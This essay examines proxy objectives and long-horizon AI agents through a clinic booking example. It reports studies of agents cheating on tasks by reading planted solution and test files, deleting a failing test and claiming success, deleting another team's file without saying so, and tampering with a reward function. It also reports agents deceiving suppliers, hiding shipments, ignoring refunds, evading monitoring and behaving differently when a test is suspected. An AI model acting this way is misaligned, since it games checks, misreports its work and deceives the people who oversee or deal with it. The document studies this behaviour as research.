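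Reward models can fail like any other proxy, even though they seem to fall outside the dilemma because they are trained evaluators that can respond to features nobody listed. In work first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems by reinforcement learning against simplified reward models. Neth reports that they observed curves much like the clinic's, with the proxy climbing while true performance rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Those experiments are several AI generations old and are best read as an early demonstration that the pattern occurs outside toy models.

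Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) studied correlated proxies, where the measured feature may be worthless in itself but usually accompanies something valuable. Neth shows that the theorem extends to these, because its proof requires the proxy to increase with the features it measures but doesn't require true utility to do so. This helps to explain why a correlation that held for years can disappear under optimisation. For example, clinics that saw many patients may also have tended to be well run, but an agent told to raise the number of patients has no reason to keep the clinic well run. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggested stopping training early, before the curve turns down, but this requires some way of telling when things are getting worse.

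### How often AI agents cheat

The theorem describes a system that fully maximises a proxy, which no real system quite does. The closest behaviour that people routinely measure is reward hacking in AI agents. Here the proxy is the check on a task, such as a set of tests for a program, and the feature it leaves out is whether the agent did the work as intended.

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file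 storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a small example of the proxy theorem, because the task measured free space but omitted the other team's needs.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
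| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the models near the top means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

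A cheating rate also depends on what counts as cheating, which is usually decided by a person or another AI model reading the record afterwards. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoided the need for this judgement by planting an opportunity to cheat. They took 89 programming and system-administration tasks from an existing benchmark and added to each a folder named "admin" containing the reference solution and the grading tests. Software in the environment logged every access to those files. They then ran five models on every task under five sets of instructions, about 2,200 runs in all.

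| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the admin folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

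Roth and colleagues regard the second row as the most realistic, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but seldom knows which loophole it will find. In that row, four of the models still opened the files in roughly an eighth to a quarter of runs. The agents cheated more on harder tasks, and in half of the runs with a hack, the first hack came in the first quarter of the run. The log records only the planted hacks, so the true rates could be higher.

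The first row is harder to interpret. A note in the folder was meant to warn agents away from the files, but as printed it only describes their purpose, so an agent that opened them without any other warning broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. That run is logged as a hack, just like one in which the agent copied the solution and didn't disclose it. The lower rows are better evidence of disregard for instructions. In one run, GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

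Plain instructions have been less effective in cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so cheating inflated the pass rate by more than half. Warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the harshest warning, some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on such tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

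Rates in ordinary use appear to be lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the set. These figures cover only severe cases and measure different behaviour, so they can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

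### What the spread between models implies

Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from a 2024 paper by John and colleagues, whose title calls it an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. Gray Swan's results are compatible with an inherent risk, but they are much harder to reconcile with the idea that cheating is inevitable. Optimisation produced all 20 models, yet one cheats nearly 80 times as often as another. Newer models also do better on the test than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Something other than the fact that the models were optimised must explain most of the difference between them.

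Training conditions are the most likely cause of cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that Anthropic trained a large model on many of its real training environments that were vulnerable to hacks, to approximate what might have happened without its usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking. The model learned to hack. This supports the view that developers can reduce cheating by fixing their objectives and environments, though Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no general solution.

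None of this refutes the theorem, which concerns a fixed proxy pushed to its maximum. Developers stop well short of the maximum and change the proxy whenever they catch a model exploiting it. A critic can therefore accept the low rates and reply that developers have only added the cheats they know about to what the proxy measures. The planted-file experiment fits that reply quite well. For most models, cheating nearly vanished when the instructions named the forbidden files, but remained common when the agent was only told to avoid hacks in general. Developers also have many shortcuts left to fix. In an audit of 1,860 benchmark tasks, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found that models told to look for shortcuts could pass 22% of the tasks without solving them.

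A low rate of cheating on one test may also not carry over to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests of reward hacking. On the first, all four cheated on at least 78% of tasks, and on the second, none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files but least often on the first of these other tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and that 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated. A low score might also reflect an ability to recognise tests, a worry that *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises about an earlier Astra model. In Hoang's chess games, an Astra model used the engine every time until a definition ruled it out.

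The spread is evidence against the claim that optimised systems must cheat at some high and fixed rate, but it doesn't show whether repairs can keep pace with new tasks. If developers start to compete on Gray Swan's ranking, the cheating rate will become a target too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train on them directly.

A booking agent whose only goal was to raise the count could let continuity fall without ever exploiting a loophole. Its cheating rate would be zero, so the ranking would not capture this more basic problem for the clinic.

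## Coherence and consequences over long periods

Critics of optimisation put slow failures, such as a gradual loss of continuity of care, down to short-sightedness, but that word covers four separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others:

- Discounting: the objective gives later effects too little weight.
- Delayed credit: training does not reveal which early choice caused a late result.
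- Accumulated error: small mistakes add up over a long run.
- Drift: the agent gradually stops pursuing the aim it started with.

### The arithmetic of long runs

A discount of γ per step multiplies the value of an effect n steps away by γⁿ. At a discount of 0.99, an effect 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its full value, and at 0.999 it counts for 61%. At the clinic, the weight given to a later effect therefore depends on the length of a step. Suppose a follow-up that slips in March leads to a hospital admission 30 weeks later. If each step is a week, a discount of 0.99 leaves the admission with 74% of its weight. If each step is one of 200 weekly bookings, the admission is 6,000 steps away and keeps only about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ of its weight. A designer who switched from weeks to bookings and kept the same discount would accidentally remove practically all of the admission's weight from the objective.

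Discounting is optional, though. The clinic's yearly total didn't use it, and the Markov reward theorem allows a discount factor of 1. So this difficulty comes from a common design choice rather than a limit of explicit objectives.

Delayed credit remains even without a discount. Suppose one choice in March raises the year's total by 1 point on average, and 500 steps each add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If the variations are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. For the average difference between the two choices to reach twice its standard error, training would need about 4,000 simulated years of each. If the effect appeared after a single step, 8 trials of each would do. Algorithms can shorten the wait by estimating partway through how well a year will end, but they have to learn those estimates from the same late results. (Overseers who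 can recognise good next steps could reward those instead, as Carlsmith argues.)

The chance of making no mistakes falls with the number of steps by the same formula that discounting applies to future rewards. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 500 steps without a mistake 0.7% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so 61% of the time. A designer can change the discount by choosing a different number, but has to build a better agent to make it more reliable.

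This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. If the 99% agent fixes nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing without one rises from 0.7% to 61%. Many jobs can also be done well despite a few mistakes. The clinic can tolerate a hundred clumsy bookings in a year if none delays urgent care.

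Independence can also fail in the other direction, when one mistake leads to more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the models received more words and had to update a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per step fell as the run went on. The models also made more mistakes when the record already contained their own mistakes. Larger models were just as prone to this, but reasoning before answering greatly reduced it. The models are now old, so their scores matter less than the mechanism, which suggests that mistakes left uncorrected in a booking agent's notes could do more damage than the original mistakes did.

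An agent can drift without making any mistakes of this kind. Suppose the managers ask it to protect continuity, but by August, after months of messages about empty slots, it is just filling gaps, even though every booking may go through correctly.

### Holding a goal and questioning it

Even an agent that overcame all four difficulties could still judge badly if its aim no longer suited the situation. Suppose a neighbouring practice closes in June and 900 of its patients, many of them seriously ill, join the clinic. An agent that kept reserving appointments so that patients could see their usual doctors would be coherent, but it would leave sick people waiting. A sensible receptionist would ask whether the instruction to protect continuity still applied.

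Long-term judgement needs both steadiness and a readiness to question an aim. These can conflict, because an agent that readily reconsiders its instructions may also be easy to talk out of them. Most experiments on long tasks measure only steadiness, because they fix the goal at the start and don't reward questioning it.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, which may be much longer than the agent takes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because few of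 the tasks are long. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of the 228.

The clinic would need more than a 50% chance of success. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Agents that correct themselves may not follow this pattern, but it shows how much the horizon can shrink as the required reliability rises.

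The trend in these horizons is better established than their exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) found that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%. Equal multiples may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

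*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These additions test judgement more directly than the coding tasks do, but METR still sets the aim of each task.

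### A year in business

Simulated businesses are closer to the clinic's work, because early decisions shape later ones. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It then looked for a support team that did not exist, and closed the business after about 18 simulated days. Every model they tested had runs that derailed, and they found no clear link between these failures and the point when the model's history no longer fit in its context window.

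Later models are much steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it, deliveries run late, and customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts. The best models use their tools at a constant rate throughout the year, with no sign of the decline that ended earlier runs.

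*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines to run for 180 days. The machines share a warehouse, orders take three days to arrive, and the agent pays for each visit to a machine. Simulated customer demand is based on the sales records of 99 real machines. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Competitors and customers' tastes change during the run, and the effects of spending on research or reputation can take weeks to appear.

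| Test | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, one year | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra, average) | About $63,000 (estimate for a strong human strategy) |
| AutoVend, 180 days | 309,000 yuan (GPT-6.1 Sol, average) | 211,000 yuan (program with fixed rules) |
| CEO-Bench, 500 days | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million (program with fixed rules) |

The comparisons use different kinds of baseline. The $63,000 figure reported by Epoch AI is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not what a human player earned. The AutoVend program is a fair opponent because it uses only information that the agents could also see. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs, while the other four models never did. Chen and colleagues chose their program's rules by trying many versions in the simulator, an advantage the models did not have. Developers have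 released stronger models since those runs.

Some agents' results vary widely between runs, which averages hide. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one CEO-Bench run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The length of the simulation cannot be the only problem, because when Chen and colleagues shortened it to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. They infer that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal, though a short run also leaves investments less time to pay off.

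AutoVend offers some evidence on whether agents learn from experience. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four units of a product for each of several machines when the warehouse held only three in total. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent then placed the three units in one machine. On day 168 it made the same impossible requests and repaired them in the same way, so it had corrected the mistake without learning to avoid it. Assets also grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on in 13 of the 15 runs, but this is weaker evidence, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because the weather, the holidays and the stock had also changed.

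All three simulations measure how steadily an agent pursues a fixed goal. The agents have to revise their plans, sometimes drastically, but they gain nothing by questioning whether profit is still the right aim.

A final balance also does not show how the agent earned it. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most, never lied. Maximising profit therefore did not require deception in this simulation, though the score did not penalise lying.

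Agents also may not treat these businesses as real. 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 and spent the year suspecting a test. The model recalled details of the benchmark's paper and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Such a low score may reflect caution in a suspected test more than an inability to run a business.

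### Where the score stops

CEO-Bench scores agents only on their cash on day 500 of the simulation, which gives them no reason to leave a working company behind. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through its own best run, yet both finished with more cash than they had started with. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and finished with the most cash, so in this case the better score coincided with the healthier company.

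A test with real money shows a similar effect. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent little on advertising and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business. Seventy-seven hours is far too short to judge a business, and a score taken that early favours the model that spends least.

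The clinic's supplier could make the same mistake by rewarding the agent only for results up to 31 December. In the weeks before that date, the agent could fill the diary with quick routine visits and leave the long, difficult ones for January.

### Drift and scatter

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

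*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found that most resisted drift, even under deliberate pressure. But many of them drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently. If the same happens in the clinic, replacing a booking agent that has drifted would not be enough, because its successor could start drifting after reading the old log.

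Both studies count any departure from the original goal as failure. That suits their purpose, but an agent that stopped trading because its instructions no longer made sense would score as badly as one that lost track of its goal. The studies therefore can't measure whether an agent questions its goal when it should.

Long runs may also make failures less consistent. Hägele, Gema, Sleight and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

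average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a patient should have an appointment in 5 days. An agent that always books it in 9 days has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. An agent that books it in 1 day half the time and in 9 days otherwise is right on average, so its average squared error, also 16, comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance incoherence. They found that incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though not in all.

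They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But variance can make up a larger share of error without errors becoming more common, since bias may have fallen faster. Some long-run failures are also consistent. Once Grok 4.7 had written its policy on duplicate shipments into its notes, it misbehaved in a consistent way. A clinic would need to guard against both consistent and inconsistent failures, and repeating a decision several times would expose only the inconsistent ones.

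### Effects that return and effects that don't

The clinic's agent also affects people its score leaves out. Economists call a cost or benefit to such third parties an externality. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) want designers to use economists' methods to work out who is affected and how, together with systems thinking to study how those effects interact and feed back. They examine how designers go wrong through ignorance, error and putting short-term goals first. Much of their framework concerns when and where to include the neglected effects in optimisation, which they do not reject.

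Lengthening the horizon helps only if a policy's side effects eventually change the quantity being measured. In the earlier booking example, offering the earliest slot served 200 patients a week, and booking patients with familiar clinicians served 194. Suppose that patients who never see the same doctor gradually stop booking, so the earliest-slot policy loses 0.5% of its weekly count each month. Its count falls below 194 in the eighth month. It still averages 194.6 over the first year, which makes it the better policy by this objective. Over two years it averages 188.9, and the same objective favours familiar clinicians.

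Now suppose the agent keeps its count high by sending complicated patients to the hospital's emergency department. The hospital's queues grow, but the clinic's count does not fall. No time horizon is long enough to bring this harm into the score, because the score leaves out the people affected. Competitive runs of Vending-Bench provide a small example. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and reasoned in one of them that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

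Social media feeds are the usual large-scale example. A platform ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies. What people see may change whom they follow and what others write, which changes the data used for later rankings. The evidence that this harms politics is disputed. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts attacking political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. But Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes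 and polarisation did not change significantly.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) object that Meta, which owns both platforms, made emergency changes to its ranking during that experiment, so the ordinary feed was not ranked as usual. Switching off a ranking algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) report a seven-week experiment in which switching the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. Users had followed new accounts while it was on and kept following them afterwards. Neither change significantly affected people's hostility towards the other party. The evidence is therefore stronger for a feedback loop than for the most common claim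 about it, that ranking by engagement makes people hate each other.

None of these experiments can show how a whole society would differ without engagement ranking, because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Everyone else, including those who write the posts, still responds to the old incentives.

### Does planning far ahead pay?

The argument so far assumes that a more capable agent could see further ahead if its objective rewarded this. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned that assumption in 2022. They distinguished work that people can assess on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expected AI to surpass people at much of the first kind of work but doubted that it would gain a comparable advantage in strategy. They suggested imagining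 a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with one run entirely by AI.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that many real systems are chaotic. Small errors in our knowledge of the present grow until even a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. If the error doubles every week, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten weeks. They add that if processing information were the key to leading well, one would expect companies and countries to choose their leaders from the very top of the range of cognitive ability, but this is not what happens.

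Some of the replies are persuasive. Selecting leaders for charisma, connections or luck would lower their average ability even if more intelligence helped at every level, so the evidence about leaders shows little. Another reply is that wealth and technology have grown for a long time and have no obvious ceiling, so a planner may do well by accumulating them without predicting any particular event. Barak and Edelman answer that a simple baseline already captures such steady trends, and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. Critics also doubt that the comparison between the two companies will stay clear, because a chief executive who follows AI advice on everything has little part in running the company.

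Results from the business simulations support both sides. Fixed rules beat four of the five models in AutoVend and every model in CEO-Bench, as Barak and Edelman might have predicted. But GPT-6.1 Sol earned over 50% more than the fixed rules in AutoVend, excluding the 40,000 yuan each started with, and the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has been rising by about $822 a month. Chen and colleagues also calculated a loose upper bound of $2.2 billion on final cash in CEO-Bench, more than a hundred times what the fixed rules earned. That bound probably overstates what foresight could achieve, because it relies on knowledge of customers that no agent has. Simulators also follow stable rules that an agent can learn, while real markets may not.

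Even if Barak and Edelman are right, a short horizon would be unsafe, because a missed follow-up can put someone in hospital months later whether or not anybody could have predicted it. But their argument changes what the clinic should want from its agent. Phoning every patient whose follow-up is overdue requires no forecast of who will fall ill, and would probably do more good than predicting October's admissions more accurately.

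## Whether judgement can arise from training on a simple objective

A booking agent might learn to phone patients about overdue follow-ups even if its reward didn't include follow-ups, because patients who feel looked after keep booking. If so, developers could train a system to have good judgement without describing it in the objective, as long as the system couldn't do well on that objective without acquiring it.

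### Abilities from a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising reward in a rich enough world is sufficient to produce every ability that makes up intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. For example, a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, received no reward until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned sound openings and safe play when ahead without a separate reward for either.

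Silver and colleagues also think that the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and build a company. The clinic's figures show the same effect on a small scale. When impersonal care slowly drove patients away, seeing familiar clinicians scored better over two years on the weekly count alone. An agent could therefore learn to protect continuity even if its reward didn't include it.

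This is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. Their examples are games and simple robot tasks, far narrower than the work of a clinic. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless. His criticism is fair when applied to the statement that intelligence "can be understood as" serving reward, since almost any behaviour can be described that way afterwards. The claim about pebbles is more definite, because it predicts that many different rewards will produce similar abilities.

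But if rewards for pebbles, food and appointments all lead to similar abilities, it is hard to predict from an agent's abilities how it will use them. A persuasive booking agent could calm a worried patient, or it could talk a patient with a complicated case into going to the emergency department instead of booking an appointment. Operational judgement, as Zhou and colleagues define it, requires a system to respect constraints as well as recognise them. Training on reward in a rich environment may well teach a system to recognise constraints, but it teaches the system to respect them only where breaking them reduces its reward.

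### One reward or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. But they think richer social behaviour involves conflicting aims, such as persuading someone today while keeping their trust for next year. A weighted sum can't reach every compromise between such aims, as the worst-case rule showed.

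They add that keeping the rewards separate has a practical advantage. An agent that receives separate scores for speed and continuity can follow one set of priorities while learning what it would do under others. If the clinic's managers later decide that continuity matters more, that agent can switch almost at once, while one that has only received the combined score has to learn again.

Their biological evidence is less decisive. Animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. Dopamine, often taken for the brain's reward signal, seems to track whether a reward was better than expected. These findings suggest that brains don't add up rewards with fixed weights. But a single reward can still vary with hunger if the state includes the animal's hunger. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees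 with Vamplew and colleagues about human reward, but warns that rewards with several parts are complex to design.

Evolution looks like a counterexample to the view of Vamplew and colleagues, because selection for reproductive success alone produced animals with many drives. They reply that the process that builds a mind is different from the mind it builds. They grant that an artificial agent might also develop several internal rewards from a single external one, and argue only that designing them in is more practical. This concedes the main point to defenders of a simple objective, that it could produce a system with many aims, but it doesn't follow that those aims would be good.

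Vamplew and colleagues find the pebble collector alarming for that reason. It resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent system that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. They also describe agents that trade home-generated electricity on behalf of householders. Such an agent might lower its household's bills by submitting bluff bids, which would show social skill but be unacceptable.

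### What a training signal does

AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people on all sides of this dispute expect too much of rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner holds that a reward changes a system without necessarily becoming its goal.

A one-number agent shows how this works. Suppose it must either ask a nurse before moving a wound check or move it without asking, and a number θ sets the probability p that it asks:

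p = eᶿ / (1 + eᶿ)

At θ = 0 the probability is 50%. After each attempt, a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, adjusts θ:

change in θ = step size × reward × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. It is 1 − p if the agent asked and −p if it did not. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 for asking moves θ to 0.5 and the probability of asking to 62%. A second rewarded question raises it to 71%. Training uses the reward to adjust θ, but the agent chooses using p alone. Once training stops, the agent can keep asking nurses without any reward.

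A reward adjusts a large network's billions of parameters to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward reinforces those. The robot may later discover how the button works, but it has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing has yet trained it to care about the button.

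Turner argues that selecting systems that get high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a system is trained to reach a bin that is the only red object in the room, the same training selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people care about friends and dogs.

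Turner also rejects the common strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting the AI to care only about that function, according to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. Similarly, training an AI on an objective that doesn't describe judgement might still help to produce it.

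### What next-word prediction carries over

Language models are the best example. In their first stage of training, the loss for each word is

loss = −ln p

where p is now the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "The blood test was abnormal, so the receptionist brought her appointment" and the next word is "forward". A model that gave "forward" a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61 on that word, and one that gave it 80% has a loss of 0.22. The formula contains nothing about patients or prudence. But across millions of texts, a model can lower its loss by learning what careful people do and what tends to happen when they are careless.

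Silver and colleagues doubted that prediction was enough, because a forecast does not determine how a system should act. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes explains how language models avoid this problem. A model writes out the words it predicts, so its forecast of what a person would write becomes its own behaviour. It therefore tends to acquire the habits and values behind human writing.

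Byrnes thinks that this first stage does most of the work, and gives some made-up figures for a model's chance of writing a difficult proof correctly:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After next-word prediction | 0.1% |
| After feedback from people or AI | 1% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 30% |

On these figures, training on prediction multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300. Later training would then mostly choose among patterns the model already had. Byrnes warns that this may change as developers use rewards more heavily.

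The judgement in this example comes from the text. The same loss, applied to the records of a callous clinic, would teach a model to predict callousness. Human writing contains both callous and caring conduct, and the later stages of training influence which one appears. Byrnes fears that these stages can also do damage. Training on approval removes rude and incoherent answers, but it can't distinguish lasting decency from decency that would end at the first opportunity, because the two look the same. Rewarding success by any means may then favour decency that doesn't last. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, so such damage is evidently not inevitable with each new model.

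### Replies to Turner

Readers of Turner's essays pointed out that some systems do aim at reward. AlphaZero searches ahead for moves with the best predicted result, so an estimate of its reward guides every choice. Turner has since limited the 2022 essay's claims to policy-gradient methods without that kind of planning.

Another reply defends the usual way of thinking, which is that training corrects behaviour that scores badly, so a system that scores well in many varied situations will probably score well in new ones. It says that anybody who prefers to reason about how each update shapes a system should show that this predicts the behaviour of real models better. That demand seems reasonable, and Turner's examples of pizza and rubbish don't meet it.

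Faulty rewards also remain a problem. If a trainer wants a robot to value diamonds but sometimes rewards it for cubic zirconia, each mistake pushes it towards valuing the wrong stones, whether or not the robot cares about reward. Other readers complained that Turner does not explain how to build a particular motive. Turner agrees that how to grow good motives inside a system is the main unsolved question.

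In December 2025 Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, revisited the argument in light of widespread reward hacking. Turner holds that a true reward optimiser, if it had to choose between getting the reward and completing the task, would reliably choose the reward. Turner distinguishes this from finding a shortcut, as a model does when it writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude model that researchers had nudged towards tampering with its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

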